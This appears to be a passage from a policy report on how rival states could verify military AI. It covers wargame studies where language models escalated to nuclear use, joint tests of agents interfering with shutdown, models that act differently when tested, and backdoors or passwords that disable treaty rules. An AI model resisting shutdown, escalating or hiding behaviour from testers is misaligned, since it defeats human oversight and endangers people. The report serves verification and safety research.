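On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

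The limits on military use were purely contractual, which is the most useful fact in the record for a foreign government. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have told Chinese officials from its own observation whether the military was keeping to the policy. Hegseth had also instructed the Pentagon in January to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A rival that wants to know the limits on American military AI should therefore study American law and military orders before any company's usage policy.

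The record is more encouraging about identifying models. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it remotely. Updating it means installing a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. A hash taken after approval would stay valid until the model is next replaced. A rival would most like to see these approval tests, but the Pentagon has no reason to share them.

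Even with that access, Pentagon officials argued that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, though they later conceded in California that it was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at the appeals hearing worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box". The government had an interest in stressing its doubts because it was defending the exclusion. Still, if it can raise such doubts about an American company's model on its own computers, a foreign government with no access has much less reason for confidence.

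The dispute also shows that what outsiders can learn about a military model depends on the country's institutions. The court published internal emails and sworn statements about a model built for classified work. A Chinese developer is very unlikely to sue the People's Liberation Army in open court, so American analysts can't expect a similar record from China.

### Commercial models in simulated crises

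Outsiders who can't test military models have tested commercial ones in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one language model played the leaders of eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

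One of the five, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without the usual fine-tuning. It was far more violent than the finished GPT-4, even though the two models shared their pretraining. A military might not remove all the fine-tuning, but the comparison shows that a finished product may reveal little about a military version trained differently.

Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to models simulating such teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. Their choices also changed depending on whether the model first wrote out a discussion among the players.

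The newest studies report very different rates of nuclear use. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of Payne's 21 games between rival nuclear powers. Jensen and colleagues counted nuclear threats as well as use, and the highest rate they found was 23% of answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's rate is per game and theirs is per answer. A model that chose a nuclear option in 8% of independent decisions would choose one at least once in about 74% of 16-decision games (1 − 0.92¹⁶ ≈ 0.74).

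None of these rates can be applied to Lantern. The models in the games had final authority, whereas a general staff is more likely to ask a model for options and then debate them. The researchers also wrote the list of actions, and a model given a nuclear strike as an option may respond as if it were playing a game. Most importantly, nobody outside Norvia has the military weights, instructions or data. The studies are more useful for suggesting questions about Lantern, such as whether a deadline changes its advice or whether that advice becomes bolder when Lantern represents a whole team.

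### Two pledges on human control

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in similar words in their published accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to it. Neither account provided for any checks on compliance.

The 2026 pledge is broader and much less clear. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human being involved.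 The first version would require human involvement in a single drone's choice of target, while the last would let that drone choose its own targets once a general had ordered the operation.

The public account of the November pledge comes from the American side. China's foreign ministry commented on an earlier meeting between the two leaders in September, when a journalist asked about the American use of "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The ministry's spokesperson said that the leaders had discussed AI in depth and that China respected the American wording, but did not mention a military pledge. China did call for human control of AI weapons in a 2021 position paper, so the November pledge would fit its stated policy. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will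 work. Without an agreed text, the two governments could agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether it violated the pledge.

### What compliance would look like

Suppose Norvia and Estmark made the same pledge and wanted to back it with evidence. Norvia could start by publishing its procedures, which would show who has to approve what. But a procedure can require a human's approval without requiring much thought. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves commanders to work out what is appropriate. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system proposed. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently. A pledge that only requires a human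 to be "involved" would not settle whether a 20-second check is acceptable or an independent examination is needed.

Norvia could also invite Estmark to watch an exercise. Norvia's officers would rehearse, so an impressive performance would prove little, but the timing could still reveal that a decision was automated. If Norvia's forces launched a major counter-attack two seconds after a simulated strike, no person could have weighed the decision. A delay of ten minutes would be much weaker evidence of human judgement, since a computer could be programmed to wait that long.

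Signed logs could show more by listing each recommendation, the officer who approved it, the time taken and any changes. But if officers approved all of 1,000 recommendations, the logs alone wouldn't show whether the model was excellent or the officers weren't reading. Airports address a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. Norvia could insert 50 plainly bad recommendations in the same way. If officers read only half of what they approved, and always caught a bad recommendation when they read it, they would catch about 25 and have only about a one in 80,000 chance of catching 40 or more.

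Officers who know they are in an exercise may read more carefully than usual, just as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Logs from real operations would avoid this problem. Norvia is unlikely to hand over the full logs, but it might agree to release a few summary statistics, such as the median time per approval, after both states had checked the method for computing them.

### Checking what an AI can command

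Norvia could avoid some of these problems by showing that its weapons give AI no way to issue certain commands. Estmark would then have less need to know the AI's dispositions. In *AI Verification* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt works out how inspectors might check whether AI can issue such commands.

No military would let a rival read all the software in a drone, and inspectors could not understand the machine-learned parts anyway. Mittelsteadt therefore divides the drone into parts. "Quarantine zones", such as the operating system, stay closed, and inspectors simply assume that an AI may control them. "Verification zones" are open to inspection and contain the functions that humans must control. For an armed drone, the inspection would go roughly as follows:

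1. The two states agree that the subsystem that releases weapons is a verification zone.
2. Inspectors confirm that this subsystem contains no AI.
3. They trace every route by which a command can reach it.
4. If a command could come from a quarantine zone, they can't rule out that an AI could fire the weapon. If every route leads back to a human through open, AI-free parts, the drone passes.

The routes between the closed parts and the weapon could run through a checkpoint, a program short enough for an inspector to read. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block any order from that AI to fire. A stricter design would have no physical connection between the closed parts and the weapon.

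Inspectors could also look for AI chips in the weapon-release subsystem without reading any code. Mittelsteadt treats this as a first check, because ordinary processors can run AI too, but more slowly. The test has become weaker since 2021 because small language models now run on laptops and many ordinary phone chips include circuits for AI.

Norvia could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a device that regularly hashes the code and broadcasts the result, though a drone in combat could hardly broadcast without revealing its position. Another idea is a sensor that monitors the faint radiation electronics emit when they run code and raises an alarm if the drone's normal pattern changes. Researchers funded by the Pentagon's DARPA detected malware this way more than 99% of the time, but chips age, and radar and power lines interfere with the signal.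 When Mittelsteadt wrote, both devices were hypothetical, and nobody had established how well the sensor would work on machine-learning systems. Most existing weapons also don't divide neatly into zones, so states would have to design new weapons that do.

The method also can't detect whether an AI influenced the person giving the command. If Lantern recommends a strike and a tired officer approves it, the command comes from a human, so the drone passes the check.

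Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI weapons in general as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, much lower than their rating for data centre rules. They attribute this to technical limits and political sensitivity, since the devices are both mobile and military. Inspectors can surround a data centre with permanent equipment, but a drone moves around and its crew can reload its software in the field. A rival that learned how the drone worked could also use the knowledge to shoot it down. The zones would be more practical for a small number of fixed systems, such as the links that carry nuclear launch orders, though states may not let inspectors near them.

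### Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can visit only the sites Norvia has declared, so evidence of undeclared models has to come from elsewhere. Harack and colleagues note that a state's own intelligence gathering can reveal the broad outline of a rival's effort, such as its investment in chips or power supply, but can't reliably reveal what the chips are computing. Estmark would need someone from inside Norvia's program, or a document from it, to find that out.

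Outsiders can take years to learn about a secret military system, as the Soviet system Perimeter shows. It went on duty in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the Soviet leadership. Once the leaders had switched it on, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If it found both, it would pass the power to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. The Western public learned of it only in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it. Later interviews with people who had worked on it indicated that the officers were the last human check and that the designers had considered a fully automatic version, which nobody outside could have distinguished from the one with officers.

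Insiders may also stay silent. Suppose each person who knows about a secret model has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance of a leak within a year is 99%. If 20 people know, it is about 10%, and a leak becomes more likely than not only after about seven years, by which time Norvia would have replaced the model several times.

Insiders may also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector known as "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story in its public case for war, and in 2011 he admitted he had made it up. Estmark's officials would be especially likely to believe a defector who told them what they already feared about Lantern.

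Cryptography could help them check such a story. If Norvia had already sent Estmark hashes of its declared models and logs, Estmark could compare a leaked file with them. A match would prove that the file was genuine. A file that matched nothing could be an undeclared model or a forgery. The defector's account of where the model ran would then give inspectors a place to look, if Norvia let them in.

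A spy might instead steal the weights of the secret model, which Estmark could then test at leisure. But Norvia could replace the model the following month or leave a decoy for spies to find. Estmark also couldn't show the evidence to anyone without exposing its source. If the theft were discovered, Norvia would probably treat it as preparation for an attack and be even less willing to admit inspectors.

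An agreement could make it safer for insiders to report violations. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report wrongdoing to their own authorities, but giving the same information to a rival state would be espionage. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that disarmament treaties require each state to give its citizens a legal right to report violations to an international body. Norvia could agree to this and still punish informants quietly, so Estmark would have to watch how Norvia treated the first engineer who used that right.

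## What can rivals do without full verification?

Two states that can't agree on inspections can still reduce the risk of misreading each other. Norvia could tell Estmark before giving its own crisis-planning model, Lantern, a new role, or call when one of its AI agents breaks into a foreign network. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats such steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding ways for rivals to become more transparent and communicate better without limiting their weapons.

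### What the Cold War measures achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The next year, Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link, the first hotline. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to help the ship. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow didn't have to rely entirely on his word.

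In a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies agreed to stay out of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, although in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement needed no inspectors because the crew of the affected ship saw the violation themselves.

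Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, 35 states had to give 42 days' notice of any military exercise in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers to the larger ones. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, which the other state had no right to refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987. Because states had to announce large exercises, an unannounced one became a warning sign.

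The joint experiment of 1988 dealt with a technical dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States hadn't ratified it, largely because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site, which helped make the joint experiment possible. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to a test in Nevada, and in September American scientists took theirs to a test in Kazakhstan. Each side could compare the two methods on the same explosion. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

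### How far they fit AI

Lonergan argues that both governments face a trade-off because they are competing for the military advantages of AI but also fear that it could cause miscalculation between nuclear powers. Beijing also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Lonergan expects the Cold War record to be useful, but sees new difficulties and opportunities in the politics and the technology.

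A hotline is the easiest measure to copy, since it needs only equipment and people with the authority to answer. An essay in Lawfare proposes adding an AI version of a 1971 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to warn each other of nuclear accidents and some missile launches. Under the AI version, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

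Such notices would be weaker evidence than the Stockholm ones. Satellites could spot 13,000 unannounced soldiers, but Estmark can't see Norvia replace Lantern with a bolder version. If Norvia announces nothing, Estmark can't tell whether Norvia made no change or hid one.

Rules modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement might forbid one state's AI agents to enter the computer systems of the other's hospitals or power grids. The victim would often notice a violation, as a ship's crew would. But unlike a warship, which flies a flag, an agent can attack through hacked computers in a third country, so the victim may spend weeks working out who sent it.

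The 1988 experiment may be the best model for AI. The two sides learned how well their instruments worked without having to trust each other's reports or open their whole arsenals to inspection.

### The American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China already have direct lines, which War on the Rocks traces to a presidential telephone link announced in April 1998 and a defence link agreed in 2008. The presidential link failed an early test. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

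The current talks on AI began with the summit in Beijing in May 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments.

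In September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Less than two weeks earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and Beijing had denied the accusation.

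Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel later that month in Washington, but their governments published different texts. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese text.

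The difference may be harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But others reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could claim that the system responsible wasn't superintelligent. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what the notices would contain.

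The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement announcing this agreement gave few details.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a more specific account of the plans for the November talks. It suggested that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report one. Setting consequences for failing to report would go beyond a voluntary measure.

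Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

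The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips at the time of the meeting.

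It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. In October, China's foreign ministry declined to give a date. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the round as set for that month, but no clear public report of it had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments have announced no verification measures. Lonergan points out that the September arrangements have no means of checking or enforcing anything. If Bessent's exchange goes ahead, each side would hear how the other says it tests its models, but neither would have to run those tests or show the results.

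### What an alert could prove

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, argues that a dedicated AI channel would be faster and more resilient than existing lines, with better protocols and more expertise. The channel would handle events such as a malfunctioning autonomous system, or a hijacked one that attacks infrastructure in several countries, so the officials who answer would need to understand the technical details at once. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the maritime talks that the two militaries have held since 1998.

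Suppose a Norvian agent breaks into the computers that run Estmark's largest port. Estmark thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Norvia calls within the hour to say it was an accident. If Norvia would make that call after 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks, the call raises Estmark's confidence that it was an accident from 50% to 67%.

Norvia could add the agent's passwords, the addresses it is using and a record of what it has done to its alert. Estmark could then lock the agent out, so an attacker who sent these details would be giving up the attack. If Norvia would send all this after 60% of accidents and 5% of attacks, receiving it would raise Estmark's confidence that the incident was an accident to 92%. A channel is more useful if the two states agree beforehand what an alert must contain.

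Norvia can report only the incidents it knows about. Private companies run most of the leading agents, so their government may learn of an incident late. Lim and Kok mention a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They also quote the researcher Manoj Harjani, who thinks the alert system is easily achievable but doubts whether the two sides would use it effectively. Lim and Kok add that the system does not involve the private sector.

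Regular reports would also provide some evidence about the models' dispositions. After 50 reports, Estmark might notice that Norvian agents tend to go wrong when someone tries to stop them halfway through a task. But Norvia would choose which incidents to report, so the pattern might reflect those choices as much as the models themselves.

### Who could run tests both sides believe?

An outside tester would need to be independent of both governments, have access to the models that matter and be skilled enough to test them, and no existing body meets all three requirements.

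| Tester | Independence | Access | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes, such as CAISI and UK AISI | Low in a rival's eyes | Good at home, open-weight models abroad | High |
| Their international network | Broader, but without China | Depends on its members | High, but uneven |
| Private evaluators, such as Apollo Research | From governments, partly. From developers, less | Whatever developers allow | High |
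| Chinese bodies, such as Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Low in American eyes | Open-weight models and public services | High in several areas |
| A neutral host, such as Singapore | Fairly high | None without consent | Good, but with a smaller staff |
| A UN body | High in principle | None | It would have to build a laboratory |

National institutes do the most thorough work, but a rival will suspect their choice of questions. The international network of AI safety institutes could reduce this suspicion, because its members would have to agree on the tests. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the network left China out when it launched in November 2024. In 2025 China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a coalition of existing institutes rather than a single government laboratory.

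Private evaluators depend on developers for access, and a government can stop a developer from granting it. In 2026, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use its Mythos model. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. So even a tester that both sides trusted might be unable to examine the strongest American models.

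Singapore has working relations with both the United States and China, and in 2025 it hosted a meeting at which American, Chinese and other researchers agreed on priorities for safety research. It also belongs to the institutes' network and has led joint tests there. Washington and Beijing could each suspect the host of favouring the other, so they would probably want their own people present. Singapore would provide the building, the machines and the referee, and the two rivals would provide most of the expertise.

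The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, has 40 experts from around the world. Their job is to assess existing research, and they have no power to make anyone hand over a model. The panel could still review a joint test and say whether its conclusions followed from the data.

### Proof first or trust first?

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that diplomats are wrong to put trust before verification. In Dong's account, states did not wait for trust to begin Cold War arms control, because seismometers, satellites and inspections made it less necessary. Dong proposes that AI safety begin the same way, with tests that third parties run and others can repeat, and with tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. American and Chinese scientists, together with others, would decide what evidence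 to require before a system is deployed.

Dong complains that American institutions write most of the standards for judging American products, and that access to the strongest models follows political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong also concedes that Washington has little reason to trust a Chinese safety pledge without external checks. Verification would not end arguments about red lines or the origin of test data. It would also have to be continuous, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test.

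MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, favour the opposite order, starting with a modest exchange between technical experts. The experts would not bargain or aim for shared norms. Each side would describe how it tests for and reduces a few dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. Each would adopt whatever it found useful. Red lines could come later, once the two sides had regained a minimum of trust. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

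They also want the right people to attend talks. For a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

The test-ban history gives each side some support. The 1974 treaty remained unratified for years while governments argued about measurement, and the joint experiment helped end the argument, as Dong would expect. But the experiment happened only after relations had improved under Mikhail Gorbachev. Dong's plan also faces the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, since a state may refuse the access that proof requires.

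For the next year or two, the disagreement may not matter much, because both plans start with experts comparing ways to test models. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), shared approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to evade control, are likewise among the most valuable things the talks could produce. At a Brookings event in October, Carnegie's Matt Sheehan suggested comparing notes on loss of control and on models that recognise when they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Unlike much of the official agenda, these subjects directly concern models' dispositions. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data for it.

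Unofficial talks can also help rivals prepare for official ones. Brookings (2025) describes a dialogue in which American and Chinese experts held 11 rounds of talks in just over five years. The participants found early on that they lacked common definitions of basic terms, so they wrote a glossary.

A more ambitious product of such contacts appeared on 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum, bring together 12 American, Chinese and European authors. They look at how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and propose three approaches that complement each other:

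- Oversight-based verification, which would presumably include inspections, interviews and tests by outsiders.
- Proof-based verification, where cryptographic records of training and zero-knowledge proofs seem to belong.
- Infrastructure-based verification, which suggests checks built into chips, networks and data centres.

The three methods would fail in different ways. Lantern might fool an outside tester, for example, but it couldn't change a signed record of which model was running. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the methods are more mature than others, and call for more research, testing and talks with governments and companies. They also discuss how to make the research trustworthy to both countries.

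### Which research rivals can share

Sharing safety research can help a rival in unwanted ways. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to do harm. They conclude that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

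Some safety work is much easier for rivals to share than other work. Nobody can learn to build a weapon from a protocol for reporting incidents or a way to compare two hashes. But the answer key to a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen contains some of the knowledge that the test is meant to keep from spreading. Similarly, a set of hard hacking tasks can be used to train a better hacker.

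Tests of dispositions are mostly safer to share. A scenario that tests whether an agent accepts shutdown doesn't teach anyone how to do something dangerous. But a list of phrases that hijack a particular military model could be used to attack it. The two sides could discuss their methods freely, as long as they kept the scenarios for the next test secret.

### A joint test of an open model

The two countries could try this out on open-weight models, which both could test at home. They might choose one Chinese and one American model, and limit the first round to a question with little political content, such as how often an agent interferes with an attempt to shut it down. For each model, the exercise could go like this:

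1. The teams confirm by hash that they have the same weights. They agree on the software, the settings and what counts as interference.
2. Each team secretly writes 200 scenarios, half in English and half in Mandarin, and sends the other a hash of the file.
3. Each team runs its own scenarios ten times and sends a hash of the results.
4. The teams exchange scenarios, check them against the hashes and run each other's.
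5. Each sends a hash of the second set of results. Both then reveal everything.

The hashes prevent a team from changing its scenarios or its results after seeing the other's. The comparison might come out as follows, with invented figures for the share of runs in which the model interfered:

| | Run by the American team | Run by the Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| American scenarios | 12% | 13% |
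| Chinese scenarios | 4% | 4% |

Each figure comes from 2,000 runs. At these rates, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about two percentage points between two teams running the same scenarios, so the teams agree on what the model did. The large gap is between the two sets of scenarios. When the teams read them, they might find that the Chinese ones more often told the model to allow shutdown, an instruction that made a great difference when Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model. That would give them a factual explanation for a result that each might otherwise have blamed on the other's bias.

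If the American scenarios had produced 12% in one country and 25% in the other, something would be wrong with a team's equipment, grading or honesty. The teams could compare transcripts of the same scenarios, and a third laboratory could repeat the runs.

A second round could measure how well each side finds hidden behaviour. Singapore's institute could prepare ten copies of a small model and secretly train three of them to resist shutdown only when a deadline is close. Each team would try to identify the three, and a team guessing at random would succeed about once in 120 attempts. One success would not establish a reliable detection rate, so the institute would have to repeat the exercise with other behaviours, including some that its staff had worked hard to disguise.

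Each government would probably keep its best methods secret, so the measured rates could understate what the two governments can detect. They would still have shared figures for how often an agreed method misses a hidden behaviour and how often it wrongly flags a clean model. A later round could use a closed commercial model on the host's machines, where both teams could submit tests without being able to copy the weights.

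## Should an agreement be about values at all?

Joint tests could take years to produce results that both governments trust, so negotiators may ask whether an agreement needs to cover values. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The system may be too weak to cause one, the controls around it may prevent one, or it may be trustworthy enough to behave well even when it could do great harm. Only the argument from trustworthiness depends directly on the system's values. States could instead agree to limit how capable their systems become or what the systems are allowed to do.

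### Making the treaty one of the model's values

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, keeps the focus on values. It proposes that states train their AI agents to carry out an order unless the order, or a step towards fulfilling it, would breach a particular treaty. Developers would use the treaty's text much as Anthropic uses its constitution.

The proposal addresses a problem that honest governments would have too. An AI agent loyal only to its government might break a treaty without orders whenever it judged that doing so would help. A human official might refuse, leak the plan or fear prosecution, but an AI agent has less reason to do any of these. The other state couldn't tell whether a minister had ordered the breach and would probably assume that one had.

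Before acting, a treaty-following agent might reason as follows:

1. It looks for anything in its goal or plan that might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text leaves the question open, it consults other international law or past rulings.
4. It estimates the likelihood of a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
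5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another plan.

The states would also have to decide how agents should interpret the treaty. One option is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which interpreters follow the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty, so a rival could try to mislead agents by flooding the internet with false accounts of what the parties have done. Alternatively, the states could write their own rules of interpretation, limit agents to authenticated records and set up a tribunal to settle disputes. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases so that agents had precedents before the first real incident.

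Even then, a clause may have two defensible readings. A government's lawyer would pick the one that suits the government, even if a neutral judge would pick the other. *Treaty-Following AI* says states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests, so Norvia's and Estmark's agents might follow the same treaty and behave differently.

AI systems already have some of the necessary legal skill. In 2025, AI-written briefs entered anonymously in a leading international law competition received average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis lacking. AI systems' explanations of how they reach their answers are less reliable. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that several models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but hadn't used it to reach their answers. An inspector who relied on an agent's written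 reasoning could therefore be wrong about why it had obeyed a treaty.

### Does this remove the verification problem?

If the training works, Estmark no longer has to worry that Norvian officials will order their agents to break the treaty. But it has to find out whether the agents are treaty-following, and whether they stay that way after every update. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges this. It suggests checking that the weights in use match an approved model, or having agents connect regularly to a certified server that compares some of their legal judgements with those of a trusted AI. Norvia's military would be very unlikely to send its plans through a server that Estmark helped to certify, and an undeclared agent would never connect to it.

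In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered a similar idea, a shared specification under which models refuse to help violate international agreements. They estimated that developing it would take "1–100? years". Norvia could train in a password that switches the rule off, or remove the rule by fine-tuning. Most research on preventing such fine-tuning assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, but a state might spend more than the original training cost. Scher and Thiergart still thought the idea worth pursuing because it might be cheap.

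If Norvia wants to cheat, the proposal therefore mostly moves the problem elsewhere. It is more useful against breaches that Norvia doesn't want, such as an agent acting on its own initiative or a junior officer giving an illegal order, because Norvia then has its own reasons to make the training work.

### Limiting computing power instead

Scher and Thiergart would prefer an international body to judge each project on the evidence for its safety. They rely instead on the amount of computing used in pretraining because nobody yet knows how to classify future AI development as safe or dangerous, and very large training runs are currently a rough sign of danger.

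Computing also leaves physical evidence. The two researchers calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B in the ordinary way moves about 131 gigabytes a second into and out of each group of 128 chips, while answering questions needs only about 85 kilobytes a second. Inspectors could therefore make large training runs impractical by requiring slow connections between the groups, without reading any code. Newer training methods would narrow the gap to a factor of about 150, but the researchers doubt it will close.

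*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The aim is to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI applications in use.

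They propose a halt because they think nobody can certify that a superintelligent system has safe values. In their view, neither developers nor regulators can predict from a system's weights how it would act in unfamiliar situations. A halt also has to come early, because once a dangerous system exists, inspectors must monitor everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

Some developers hope to have AI systems do the missing safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones may be untrustworthy. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had spent years solving such problems, among other conditions.

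Their argument is about systems far more capable than people. Even if they are right that nobody could certify such a system, inspectors might still learn something useful about a present-day model like Norvia's Lantern. They acknowledge that the halt would also sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create powers that governments could abuse. They say there is no political will for it yet.

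### What a limit on computing misses

The link between computing and capability weakens as software improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by this effect: with better software, developers need less computing to reach the same capability. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, a permitted training run will match one that is k times larger, and uses today's methods, after

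t = log k ÷ log g years

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of g = 3. At that rate, a run at their limit of 10²⁴ operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ (k = 100) after about 4.2 years. A forum post titled *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate for catching up with existing models, which would shorten the time to under 14 months. A commenter objected that some of the models in the comparison had used unusually large amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which would inflate the estimate.

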